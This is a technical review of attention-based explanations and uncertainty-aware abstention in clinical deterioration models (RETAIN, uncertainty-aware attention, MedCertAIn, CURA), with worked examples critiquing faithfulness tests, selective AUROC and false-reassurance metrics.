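In an ordinary recurrent network, the hidden state for 3 a.m. already contains a summary of every earlier hour. A large weight on that hidden state could therefore stem from a measurement taken the previous evening. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, avoided this problem by using recurrent networks only to produce the weights, while the measurements themselves reach the score by a simpler route:

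1. For each hour $j$, the model multiplies the list of measurements $x_j$ by a learned matrix $E$. The result, $v_j = E x_j$, contains information from hour $j$ only.
2. One recurrent network reads the $v_j$ from newest to oldest and gives each hour a number. A softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to 1.
3. A second recurrent network reads the same sequence and gives each hour a list of weights $\beta_j$ between −1 and 1, one for each entry of $v_j$.
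4. The model multiplies each $v_j$ by its weights, adds up the hours and converts the sum into a risk.

$$p = \sigma\Bigl(w^\top \sum_j \alpha_j\,\beta_j \odot v_j + b\Bigr)$$

Because $v_j$ is a weighted sum of the measurements, the formula splits into one term for each variable $k$ at each hour $j$. With $E_k$ for the column of $E$ that belongs to variable $k$, its contribution is

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, w^\top(\beta_j \odot E_k)\; x_{j,k}$$

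The contributions and the constant $b$ sum exactly to the risk on the log-odds scale. A contribution can be negative, but $\alpha_j$ is always positive and shows only how heavily an hour counts.

Suppose $b$ is −4.0, a lactate result from six hours ago contributes +1.2, the current breathing rate +0.8, the current pulse +0.4 and everything else −0.3. The sum is −1.9, which corresponds to a risk of 13%. Without the lactate term, the sum would be −3.1 and the risk 4.3%.

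If nobody had measured lactate, the model's output would differ from that second figure. The formula holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, but both networks read the whole record, so removing the lactate result would change the weights for every hour. If the term for breathing rate rose from 0.8 to 1.5 as a result, the risk would be 8.3%. The contributions are arithmetically exact, but they don't give the effect of removing a measurement.

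Choi and colleagues' inputs were mostly codes that are either present or absent, but ward data also include continuous measurements. The contribution of a continuous measurement is proportional to its value, so it depends on where the scale has its zero. A temperature of 37.0°C can have a large contribution when entered in degrees Celsius, but it has none when entered as a deviation from 37.

Reading backwards lets the weights for old hours change as new data arrive, but the software has to reread the whole stay each time it updates the score. In a forward reading, the networks would give the first hour the same raw weight at every later prediction. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020), which adapted RETAIN to forecast blood glucose in people with diabetes, found no benefit from the reversed order.

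Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on records from Sutter Health, an American health system. The model's input was 18 months of diagnoses, drugs and procedures for 3,884 people who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not. RETAIN's design is more readable than that of an ordinary two-layer recurrent network, but both had an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.790 for logistic regression on code counts.

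The evidence that RETAIN's contributions make sense comes from one patient. Early visits for skin problems contributed little, while recent codes for an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and narrowed arteries contributed most. Reversing the order of the same visits lowered the predicted risk from 24.7% to 9.0%. Without the weights, RETAIN's sum would be the same in any order, so this drop shows that the weights strongly affect the score.

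In another run, Choi and colleagues added two heart drugs to the record and the predicted risk fell to 21.7%. They suggest that proper medication can lower a patient's risk, but the contributions describe the model's score and can't separate a drug's effect from other differences between patients who do and don't receive it.

In *Deep Interpretable Early Warning System for the Detection of Clinical Deterioration*, Shamout, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used a model with attention to predict cardiac arrest, death or unplanned transfer to intensive care in ward patients. The model fills the gaps between routine vital-sign measurements. On 359,481 sets of vital signs from hospitals in Oxford, its AUROC was 0.880, against 0.866 for NEWS. They report that the attention weights pick out the past trends most correlated with the predicted risk. Such a correlation could also arise if the score depended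 on something else that changes at the same time.

### Drawing each weight from a distribution

RETAIN gives a single value for each weight, however poor the data behind it. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction*, replaced that value with a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Before the softmax or other squashing function $\pi$ that yields the weight, the model draws

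$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,1), \qquad a = \pi(z)$$

The recurrent networks compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each attention weight from the patient's record, so the weight on the same variable can have a narrow distribution in one patient and a wide one in another. An older method switches each weight on or off at random, which ties the variance to the mean, so a weight that is on half the time must have the largest possible variance.

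Heo and colleagues also apply dropout to the recurrent networks to represent epistemic uncertainty, while $\sigma(x)$ is meant to represent uncertainty in the patient's own data. Repeated runs on one record give a range of attention weights and a range of risks, and they use the average risk as the prediction.

They compared five versions of RETAIN on three datasets:

- 4,000 intensive care records of 48 hours each, with 36 physiological signals. The four tasks were to predict death, a stay under three days, a cardiac condition and whether the patient was recovering from surgery.
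- Yearly check-ups from 2002 to 2012 for 3,699 people, 1,233 of whom received a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer in 2013.
- The first 48 hours of 22,395 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, with 14 variables. The task was to predict sepsis, which 2,624 patients had.

The next table gives averages over five random splits of each dataset, with ECE in percentage points. The "Shared noise" version uses the same standard deviation for every patient.

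| Task | AUROC, RETAIN | AUROC, patient-specific noise | ECE, RETAIN | ECE, shared noise | ECE, patient-specific noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.765 | 0.783 | 7.23 | 5.03 | 4.22 |
| Stay under three days | 0.852 | 0.863 | 2.04 | 2.74 | 1.43 |
| Cardiac condition | 0.949 | 0.956 | 5.70 | 3.55 | 3.33 |
| Recovery from surgery | 0.883 | 0.905 | 4.89 | 4.87 | 4.46 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.853 | 0.860 | 5.45 | 4.51 | 3.61 |
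| Sepsis | 0.797 | 0.802 | 3.05 | 2.04 | 1.78 |

The AUROC gains run from half a point to two points, and the error bars overlap on every task except recovery from surgery. The calibration gains are larger, and the error bars do not overlap for death, pancreatic cancer and sepsis. But shared noise, which does not vary by patient, accounts for about three quarters of the fall in ECE for death and four fifths for sepsis. These two results only weakly support the claim by Heo and colleagues that patient-specific noise is essential for calibration. Their comparison also lacks a RETAIN model recalibrated after training, for example by temperature scaling, which might have achieved as much with less computation.

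The sepsis task may also be easier than real prediction. Heo and colleagues define sepsis by a rise in an organ failure score, and the model's inputs include some of that score's components, such as urine output and level of consciousness. In some patients, the model may therefore be detecting organ failure that has already begun.

Two further tests used damaged versions of the mortality data. In the first, adding random noise left RETAIN's AUROC at 0.769, slightly above its 0.765 on clean data, so the added noise was too weak to test much. The second raised the share of missing values from 92% to 97%, which deletes more than half of the remaining measurements. RETAIN's AUROC fell to 0.713 and that of the model with patient-specific noise fell to 0.737. A version that also adds patient-specific noise to the final prediction kept an AUROC of 0.764.

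### Agreement with clinicians

To check the attention weights, Heo and colleagues asked clinicians which variables mattered in 20 of the mortality records, one man and one woman from each of ten age groups. The records averaged about 132 variables each. RETAIN picked out 75% of the variables the clinicians chose and correctly left out 68% of the others. With uncertainty-aware attention, these figures were 87% and 82%. The paper reports no error bars, and variables from one patient are not independent, so the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 2,600.

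One patient illustrates what the variance can add. Staff had just put the patient on a ventilator, and the consciousness score had dropped from 15 to 10. The model gave both variables large contributions with little variance. The contributions of heart rate, which was just below the normal range at 57, and urine output had high variance. The previous urine output value was missing, and Heo and colleagues suggest that the attention to urine may be an artefact of the missing value. Plain RETAIN instead emphasised blood pressures that were within the normal range.

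A clinician could use this display because it separates two clear warning signs from two doubtful ones. However, the clinicians in the comparison judged which variables mattered for the patient, so their agreement cannot show whether the same variables mattered for the model's score.

### The "I don't know" test

Heo and colleagues also used the spread to decide when the model should abstain. They ran each record 30 times, with fresh dropout masks and attention noise, and labelled the case "I don't know" if the standard deviation of the predictions exceeded a threshold. Plain RETAIN has no randomness, so they gave it dropout at prediction time for comparison. They set each threshold so that the model answered 70% of all cases correctly and counted the errors that remained.

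On sepsis, RETAIN with dropout was wrong on 2.51% of cases and abstained on about 28%. The uncertainty-aware version, which has noise on both the attention and the prediction, was wrong on 0.17% and abstained on 29.83%. Among the cases they answered, the error rates were 3.5% and 0.24%. The difference was smaller on pancreatic cancer, where RETAIN was wrong on 17.54% of cases and abstained on 12.46%, while the uncertainty-aware model was wrong on 14.32% and abstained on 15.68%. About one in six of the uncertainty-aware model's answers was still wrong.

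Heo and colleagues describe the 29.83% as potentially incorrect predictions that the model avoided. Most of them would probably have been correct, since only about 12% of the patients had sepsis. The 70% that the model answered correctly could all be patients without sepsis, and it could have abstained on every patient with sepsis.

For death in intensive care, they counted what the abstentions would otherwise have been:

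| Model | False alerts | Missed deaths | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN with dropout | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| Patient-specific attention noise | 7 | 22 | 10 |
| Noise on attention and prediction | 8 | 21 | 9 |

Attention noise moved more missed deaths into the group that a person would review, which matters most if a miss is counted as 20 times as bad as a false alert. It also withdrew ten correct alerts, which only does harm unless staff review the abstentions promptly. A test set held only about 400 records, too few to firmly tell the models apart.

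### Do the weights explain the score?

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model computed its output. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that an explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may look absurd to a doctor, which would help the doctor reject the prediction.

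Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the faithfulness of attention weights in recurrent networks that process text. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to a different prediction. Their first test used Kendall's tau to measure how well the weights agreed with the gradient, which measures how much the output changes with a small change in each word, and with the effect of deleting each word.

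Two of Jain and Wallace's datasets were discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, in which the network had to recognise diabetes or tell chronic from acute anaemia. Agreement between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.38 to 0.47. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, agreement rose to between 0.68 and 0.81. They suspect that the recurrent network lowers agreement because each of its hidden states may contain information from every word in the text.

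Next they changed the attention weights while holding the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In a negative film review, the original weights were largest on the word "waste" and the substitute weights were largest on "was", but the prediction was the same. They found such substitutes for many texts in every dataset.

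The diabetes summaries were a partial exception. Changing the attention weights did change the output when the network predicted diabetes, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis, but very different weights gave the same answer when it predicted no diabetes. Similarly, on a ward, explanations of why a model raised an alert might be more reliable than explanations of why it didn't, although nobody has shown that this result carries over from text to vital signs.

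In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test, which checked only whether the weights rank the attention layer's inputs correctly and ignored how the network had processed the words before that layer. They set weights to zero, starting from the largest, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and counted how many they removed before the predicted class changed. Removing only the largest weight left the decision unchanged in more than four fifths of documents.

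Ranking by gradient usually changed the decision sooner than ranking by attention weight. For every model that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking was faster at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking. In models without such mixing, the attention ranking did about as well or better. The paper concludes that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and can fail badly for groups of inputs.

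Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and altered them separately for each text. No trained model need ever produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide one explanation among several, so finding another does not make it false. They ran four tests on LSTMs, including the two tasks with discharge summaries:

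- **Equal weights.** They trained the network with the same weight on every word. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia. On news articles it hardly changed, so attention there was not needed and could not explain much.
- **Different seeds.** They trained eight copies of the network to see how much the weights vary by chance. For summaries without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes the substitutes found by Jain and Wallace less surprising.
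- **Reuse in a simpler model.** They froze the LSTM's weights and used them to guide a network that reads each word alone. On diabetes, this network scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole new model to match the original predictions with weights as different as possible. On diabetes, it kept an F1 of 0.775 while its weights diverged from the original by 0.41 on a scale that ends at 0.69. As guides for the simpler network, weights from such an adversary scored only 0.503.

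The anaemia summaries did not fit the last result, since the adversary's weights were as good a guide (0.932) as the original ones (0.931).

The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that a model can make the same predictions with quite different weights, and they say this should worry anyone who wants one true explanation. Their third test adds that trained weights are far from arbitrary, because they mark words that help another model too. The weights therefore carry information about the task, but the test doesn't show that the original LSTM relied on those words, which is what a clinician would take a highlighted word to mean.

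Judging from its design, RETAIN should do better than these LSTMs, because its weights multiply values from a single hour, as in the simple networks where agreement was high. But the recurrent networks that produce its weights still read every hour, so a measurement can also affect the score by changing the weight on a different measurement. The contribution formula does not credit the first measurement with that effect.

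### Clinical notes and clinical time series

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the tests on intensive care notes and on records of 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery. Attention improved the LSTM's AUROC by about ten points, for example from 0.74 to 0.83 when predicting death within a year. Logistic regression on word counts reached 0.82. Agreement between weights and gradients was again modest, at 0.24 to 0.49 for the LSTM, compared with 0.55 to 0.89 for a simple network.

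They then replaced the LSTM's attention weights with weights derived from the logistic regression. For death within a year, AUROC fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, and for complications of knee surgery it rose from 0.79 to 0.81. The largest drop, from 0.86 to 0.81, was in identifying 25 conditions. Weights that differed considerably from the learned ones thus gave nearly the same predictions. The models read notes, however, in which the same fact may appear many times, whereas a lactate result appears once.

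Tests on numerical series are newer and more favourable to attention. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) compares ranking inputs by attention with ranking them at random, for four types of network that have attention. It reports a standard perturbation score, averaged over tasks and datasets, which is higher if disturbing the top-ranked inputs changes the prediction more.

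| How the inputs were disturbed | Ranking | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood-based change | Attention | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.016 |
| | Random | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Removal | Attention | 0.191 | 0.068 | 0.143 | 0.038 |
| | Random | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

Attention beat chance in every network, but when the researchers removed inputs, its score was 32 times chance in one network and about 4 times chance in another. The score for a single network also more than tripled when they removed inputs instead of changing them by the neighbourhood method. Part of that increase may come from giving the network records unlike any in its training data. A hospital therefore cannot treat the result for one network as evidence about another.

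*CVTA* (2026) applies a version of Serrano and Smith's method to a model for irregularly timed series. It sets the weights of either the three most attended or the three least attended variables to zero and measures the change in prediction error. Removing the most attended variables made the predictions substantially worse, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. This test is easier than Serrano and Smith's, which compared attention with a gradient ranking. It also measures error, whereas faithfulness concerns what drove a prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct.

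*A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) uses a similar test on data that include brain-wave recordings from epilepsy. It masks the 15% of inputs that each model's own explanation ranks highest, measures the fall in AUROC, and repeats this with five random seeds. It calls an explanation stable if the fall varies little between seeds. This kind of stability does not mean that a clinician would see the same explanation after retraining, because two networks could highlight different stretches of a recording and lose the same amount of AUROC.

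### When retrained networks highlight different hours

In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues (2020) studied whether retraining changes the explanation. They used convolutional networks, which scan a series with short filters, instead of recurrent networks with attention. They scored the relevance of each time step by summing the filters' outputs at that step, weighted by each filter's effect on the predicted class. These scores add up to the network's output before its final squashing function, much as RETAIN's contributions do.

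Ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights ranked partly different time steps as most relevant. On recordings of single heartbeats, used to detect heart attacks, two networks shared on average 57% of their five most relevant time steps out of 96. Two ensembles of ten networks shared 82%. The ensembles classified heartbeats no better than single networks, with a precision of 0.814 against 0.819.

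Ensembles can agree on an explanation that is wrong, so Wickstrøm and colleagues also built artificial series in which a short spike determined the class. The nine time steps ranked most relevant for a single network included 70% of the nine that were truly relevant, compared with 74% for an ensemble. Averaging improved consistency much more than correctness.

Their method also measures the uncertainty of each explanation as the standard deviation of the relevance scores across the ten networks. It then hides every time step whose standard deviation is above the average for that patient. They tried this on blood tests for C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation, from 883 patients after abdominal surgery. Of these patients, 232 developed an infection at the surgical site. For one infected patient, the average relevance scores highlighted several periods, and the filter left only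 the rise around days 12 and 13. A second rise after the initial decline is a known sign of infection.

The filter sets its threshold relative to each patient, so it hides some time steps even when the ten networks nearly agree and keeps some even when they disagree at every step. A fixed threshold would let the software withhold a patient's explanation entirely, much as a model can abstain from giving a score.

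Wickstrøm and colleagues say the approach works with any explanation method, so a hospital could apply it to attention weights. It would capture differences between trained networks, which Heo and colleagues' variance leaves out because it comes from one network. A network trained with a different seed might place a confident weight on a different variable.

### What a high-variance weight can tell a clinician

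In Heo and colleagues' example, the contribution of urine output had high variance, and an earlier value was missing. A display that marks such variables could prompt a nurse to repeat or complete a measurement. The test with extra missing values gives some support for this, since the models with noise lost less accuracy, but it does not show that the variance was highest for the missing variables.

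However, the variance has no fixed meaning, because training does not compare $\sigma(x)$ with any measured uncertainty and penalises noise in a weight only if the noise makes predictions worse. A wide distribution may therefore mean that a variable has little effect on the score, rather than that its value is uncertain. The network also outputs $\sigma(x)$ itself, so the value can be wrongly small for a patient unlike those in the training data.

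A noisy weight also does not always matter for the decision. Suppose consciousness contributes 1.2 to the log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and heart rate contributes 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the two vary independently, their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.41. In one patient, everything else adds up to −3.2, which gives a risk of 18%, with a range of 13% to 25% one standard deviation either way. Under the costs used earlier, review is best throughout that range. In another patient, everything else adds up to −5.2, which gives a risk of 2.9%, with a range of 2.0% to 4.4%. That range crosses the 2.5% threshold between silence and review, so the same noise affects whether staff should review this patient.

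Agreement with clinicians is also a limited test of an explanation. The kidney-injury LSTMs in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* were sensitive to the recorded time of day and the mix of laboratory orders, so a faithful explanation of their predictions would have to include the hour of the blood test. A clinician asked to choose the relevant variables would probably choose creatinine and urine output. An explanation that listed only those two would match the clinician's choice but omit the model's dependence on time of day.

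Software can instead test directly how the network's output depends on a doubtful measurement, by rerunning the whole network, including the part that computes the attention weights, on several plausible values of that measurement. The Gaussian-process method does this for a missing lactate result.

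## Does abstaining on uncertain cases help? Tests on stored records

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model scores 1,000 patients. It gives 900 of them a risk of 3%, and 27 of these deteriorate. Another 80 get a risk of 15%, and 12 deteriorate. The last 20 get a risk of 55%, and 11 deteriorate. If the software alerts at a risk of 50% or higher, it classifies 95.2% of the patients correctly.

Most tests of abstention on stored records use entropy to choose which cases to hand to a person. Entropy peaks at a risk of 50%, so the 100 patients with the highest entropy are those scored 15% or 55%. Deferring them raises accuracy on the remaining 900 to 97%. But it also defers every alert, and the software still classifies 27 of the 50 patients who deteriorate as safe.

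| Policy | Alerts | Deferrals | Deteriorating patients brought to staff | Deteriorating patients called safe | Accuracy on scored patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at 50% | 20 | 0 | 11 | 39 | 95.2% |
| Alert at 50%, defer 100 | 0 | 100 | 23 | 27 | 97.0% |
| Alert at 15% | 100 | 0 | 23 | 27 | 89.6% |

Deferring these 100 patients brings the same people to staff attention as alerting at 15%, and it misses the same 27. The accuracy figures differ by seven points only because accuracy counts a false alert as an error but ignores an unnecessary deferral. On a ward, nearly all predicted risks are below 50%, so abstaining when entropy is high amounts to adding a second, lower alert threshold. A fair test therefore has to compare the abstaining model with the same model set to a lower threshold that produces the same number of prompts.

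### Selective AUROC on intensive care data

Researchers usually summarise how well abstention works with selective AUROC. They reject the most uncertain share of cases, compute AUROC on the rest, repeat this for many rejection rates and average the results. If the most uncertain cases are the ones the model gets wrong, AUROC should rise as the rejection rate grows.

In the example, AUROC falls from 0.70 for all 1,000 patients to 0.50 after the 100 deferrals. Deferral removed the patients who were easiest to rank, and the remaining 900 all have the same score. The model is perfectly calibrated, so the fall is not evidence of a problem with its probabilities.

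Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found such falls in real data. They trained models to recognise which of 25 conditions, such as kidney failure, a patient had during an intensive care stay. An LSTM processed the measurements over time and an image network processed a chest X-ray. A third model, MedFuse, joined the two networks' outputs before classifying the patient. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the Boston records, and a matching collection of X-rays. These are averages over the 25 conditions, with ECE in percentage points:

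| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM on measurements | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.42 |
| Image network on X-rays | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.41 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.08 |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 1.97 |
| MedFuse trained with extra weight on rare conditions | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.88 |

Every model trained in the ordinary way ranked patients worse after abstaining, as did DrFuse and MeTra, two other methods of combining measurements and X-rays. The paper says that combining the two sources substantially degrades selective prediction, but in its own averages MedFuse has a higher selective AUROC than either single-source model.

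Lechuga López and colleagues blame class-dependent miscalibration, meaning that the probabilities are much further off for patients who have a condition than for those who don't. MedFuse's ECE was only 2.08 points overall, but it was 49.2 points among patients with the condition and 8.9 among the others. Abstention worked worse for conditions with larger errors among the patients who had them. They conclude that a low overall ECE can conceal severe errors for rare conditions.

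The class errors are hard to interpret, though, because the formula selects patients by their true outcome. Among patients who have a condition, its observed frequency is 100% by definition, so any model that gives them less than 100% appears miscalibrated. In the example, the perfectly calibrated model has an error of 82.7 points among patients who deteriorate and 4.4 among the rest. For any calibrated model, with a share $\pi$ of patients having the condition and errors $E_1$ among them and $E_0$ among the others,

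$$\pi\,E_1 = (1-\pi)\,E_0$$

since both sides equal the average of $p(1-p)$. For one condition, "other upper respiratory disease", MedFuse had errors of 92.1 and 5.5 and an overall ECE of 0.68. A perfectly calibrated model would produce the same two class errors if about 6% of patients had the disease.

Large class errors therefore do not prove that the probabilities are wrong, but they do reflect a problem for abstention. A patient with a rare condition that the model misses usually has a low predicted risk and therefore low entropy, so entropy-based deferral will leave the case to the model. Better calibration cannot fix this, because a low risk, such as 3%, may be correct for patients who look like that one.

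### What re-weighting repaired

Lechuga López and colleagues then trained the models with extra weight on patients who had the rarer conditions. This lowered the class error for those patients and raised MedFuse's selective AUROC from 0.705 to 0.764, but its ECE more than doubled. They describe the gains across the three combined models as small, dependent on the condition and rarely statistically significant.

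The example suggests why re-weighting can raise selective AUROC while making the probabilities worse. Extra weight on positive cases raises all predicted risks. If it multiplies the odds by ten, the risks of 3%, 15% and 55% become 24%, 64% and 92%. Entropy is now highest for the middle group and lowest for the 20 sickest patients. Deferring the 100 patients with the highest entropy removes the 80 in the middle group and 20 from the large group, and AUROC on the rest is 0.64 instead of 0.50. The ranking of the patients has not changed, but the 20 sickest are no longer deferred, so they keep their alerts.

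Re-weighting in effect moved the point of greatest uncertainty from a true risk of 50% to 9%. A developer can do this without distorting the probabilities by measuring uncertainty relative to the alert threshold, as the cost-based rules do. The effect of re-weighting also means that a model can get a better selective AUROC by overestimating risk. The X-ray network had the worst ECE of the single-source models and the smallest fall in AUROC when it abstained.

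### Teaching a network to output 50% on corrupted records

In *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026) tried to build uncertainty into training. Their method, MedCertAIn, uses the MedFuse network to predict death in hospital from a chest X-ray and data from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay. It represents the network's weights as probability distributions, as in the Bayesian networks described earlier, and trains the network on two sets of examples at once.

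The first set is 4,485 ordinary training patients with known outcomes. The second has 5,347 examples on which the network should be uncertain:

- Corrupted copies of the 4,485 training patients. The researchers cut off the start of the measurements, added noise and reversed the order of time. They also cropped, flipped, blurred or inverted the X-rays.
- 862 real patients whose measurements and X-ray seem not to belong together. A separate network turns each source into a list of numbers, trained so that the two lists for one patient are similar, and the researchers picked the patients whose lists were least alike.

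Training adds a penalty, $\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\bigl[c(x_c,w)\bigr]$, to the usual objective for a Bayesian network. This is the average, over the learned weight distribution $q(w)$, of a cost $c$ on the second set, $x_c$. The cost grows as the predicted log-odds move away from zero, which corresponds to a risk of 50%, so the network learns to output a risk of about 50% when the record is damaged or its parts conflict.

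On a ward, 50% would be an extremely high risk, so a model trained this way would respond to a damaged record with an alert or a deferral. A model that falls back on the ward average would do neither. Alerting or deferring is the safer failure, but it adds work whenever a monitor sends bad data, and staff could mistake the 50% for a real estimate if the screen showed it.

On 1,242 test patients, MedCertAIn had a much higher selective AUROC than the alternatives:

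| Method | AUROC | Selective AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MedFuse | 0.819 | 0.659 | 3.22 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.820 | 0.657 | 3.53 |
| Ensemble | 0.819 | 0.657 | 3.46 |
| Dropout at prediction time | 0.822 | 0.681 | 3.61 |
| Weight distributions, without the second set | 0.820 | 0.711 | 4.63 |
| MedCertAIn | 0.835 | 0.857 | 4.32 |

Averaging several networks did not improve abstention. Most of MedCertAIn's gain came from the corrupted copies, which alone gave a selective AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.749 for the mismatched patients alone. The version that uses only measurements is closer to an early-warning model, since ward patients rarely have a daily X-ray. Its selective AUROC was 0.807, against 0.670 for the plain network, and its ordinary AUROC was 0.825, against 0.760.

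Despite this improvement, MedCertAIn's ECE was worse than the plain network's. The plain version of DrFuse reached a selective AUROC of 0.785 without any uncertainty method, but DrFuse also had by far the worst calibration, with an ECE of 8.94. This fits the pattern in the example, where inflated risks raise selective AUROC, but the published figures are not enough to establish that this is the cause.

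Abstention did not help every age group. MedCertAIn's selective AUROC was higher than its ordinary AUROC among patients over 60 (0.863 against 0.832) but lower among those aged 18 to 45 (0.723 against 0.824), with a similar fall among those aged 45 to 60.

### What the average over rejection rates includes

MedCertAIn's selective AUROC is an average over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. At 99%, about 12 of the 1,242 patients are left. If only one of them died, swapping that patient's rank with the next-ranked patient's changes AUROC by 0.09. If none died, AUROC is undefined.

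Half of the average comes from rejection rates of 50% and above, at which staff would have to review more than 600 of the 1,242 patients. Suppose two models rank patients equally well at rejection rates below 50%, but above that one has an AUROC of 0.9 and the other 0.5. Their selective AUROCs would differ by 0.2, the same as MedCertAIn's advantage over the plain network. A hospital that can review only one patient in ten would see no difference between these two models.

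MedCertAIn may well be better at low rejection rates too, but the average doesn't show whether it is. Its AUROC without rejection is slightly higher. Lechuga López and colleagues say that a hospital would have to choose its rejection threshold according to the risk it accepts and the staff it has. To choose, it needs to know how many deaths the model misses and how many reviews are needed at a few realistic rejection rates, such as 2%, 5% and 10%.

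### False reassurance

A more direct safety measure is the number of patients a model wrongly classifies as safe with high confidence. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for language models that predict outcomes from hospital discharge summaries. Its five tasks included death within 7 days of discharge, death within 30 days and death in hospital. The events were rare, at 0.7% to 2.9% of cases, similar to the rate for ward windows.

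CURA trains a language model on the task, freezes it, then trains 32 small networks on its output and averages their predicted risks. Two extra terms in the training loss shape the uncertainty. One penalises low entropy on patients for whom the average predicted risk is wrong. The other pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the event rate among the 100 or 200 most similar training patients, with more weight where those patients had mixed outcomes.

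Wang and colleagues define the false reassurance rate as the share of patients with the event who had both a predicted risk below 10% and an entropy below 0.1, on a scale where the maximum entropy is 1. CURA had the lowest rate in four of the five tasks, and dropout had a marginally lower rate for death in hospital.

This definition has a flaw when events are rare. An entropy below 0.1 already requires a risk below about 1.3%, so the 10% limit excludes almost nobody. In the opening example, the 900 patients scored 3% have an entropy of 0.19, so the false reassurance rate is zero even though the software calls 27 deteriorating patients safe. The rate can also be very different for two models that are equally unable to tell patients apart. The share of patients who died within 7 days of discharge was 0.88%. A model that gave everyone exactly that risk would have a false reassurance rate of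 100%, while one that gave everyone 2% would have a rate of zero.

A model can therefore lower its false reassurance rate by raising all its predicted risks. This matters for CURA because its training gives extra weight to rare events, which inflates predicted risks. On death within 7 days, its Brier score was 0.015, about half that of the comparison network (0.032) but still worse than the 0.009 from always predicting 0.88%. On the other four tasks, CURA also scored better than the comparison network but worse than a constant prediction.

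Wang and colleagues' other safety analysis avoids the problem by fixing the number of patients. They sorted patients by entropy, let the model handle the least uncertain share, and counted the deaths within 7 days per 1,000 patients in that share. CURA missed fewer deaths than the other methods over most of the range. Raising every risk by the same factor can improve this count only if it changes the order of the patients by entropy. A hospital can also use the count to see how many deaths it would miss for each cut in its workload.

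### Patients unlike the training data

The tests so far drew training and test patients from the same hospital, but abstention would be most valuable for patients whom the training data do not represent. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether a model's uncertainty rises for such patients. They trained eight kinds of model, including ensembles, dropout and networks with weight distributions, to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. None of the networks was recurrent, and each received 588 summary statistics of the measurements, such as the minimum over the last quarter of the period.

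They scored uncertainty by a detection AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar patient gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one.

Most methods got worse at detecting corrupted records as the corruption grew. The test multiplied one randomly chosen variable by a factor of 10 to 10,000, and larger factors should make a record look stranger. Their detection scores instead fell well below 0.5, so the models were more certain about the corrupted records than about the real ones.

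A units error shows how this can happen. Suppose a score adds up contributions on the log-odds scale, creatinine contributes 0.3 and the total is −3.5, a risk of 2.9%. A hospital that records creatinine in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre enters numbers 88 times as large. If the contribution grows in proportion, it becomes 26.4 and the total becomes 22.6. The risk is then almost 100% and the entropy almost zero. An ensemble would also fail to flag the error if all its networks had learned that high creatinine raises risk.

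**Groups left out of training.** Ulmer and colleagues excluded one group of patients at a time, such as newborns, emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, and then tested whether the models were more uncertain about that group. The models were clearly more uncertain only about newborns. Emergency admissions were the most worrying group, because uncertainty identified them barely better than chance and the models predicted their deaths poorly. The AUROC was 0.71 to 0.74 for this group, compared with about 0.85 for most of the models on patients in general.

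Models trained on MIMIC-III were tested on patients from eICU, and vice versa. Although the measurements in the two databases hardly overlapped, the uncertainty of most networks did not reliably distinguish patients in one database from patients in the other, and the few networks that succeeded failed when the databases were swapped. Two simple methods that learn what training records look like, without predicting any outcome, did best.

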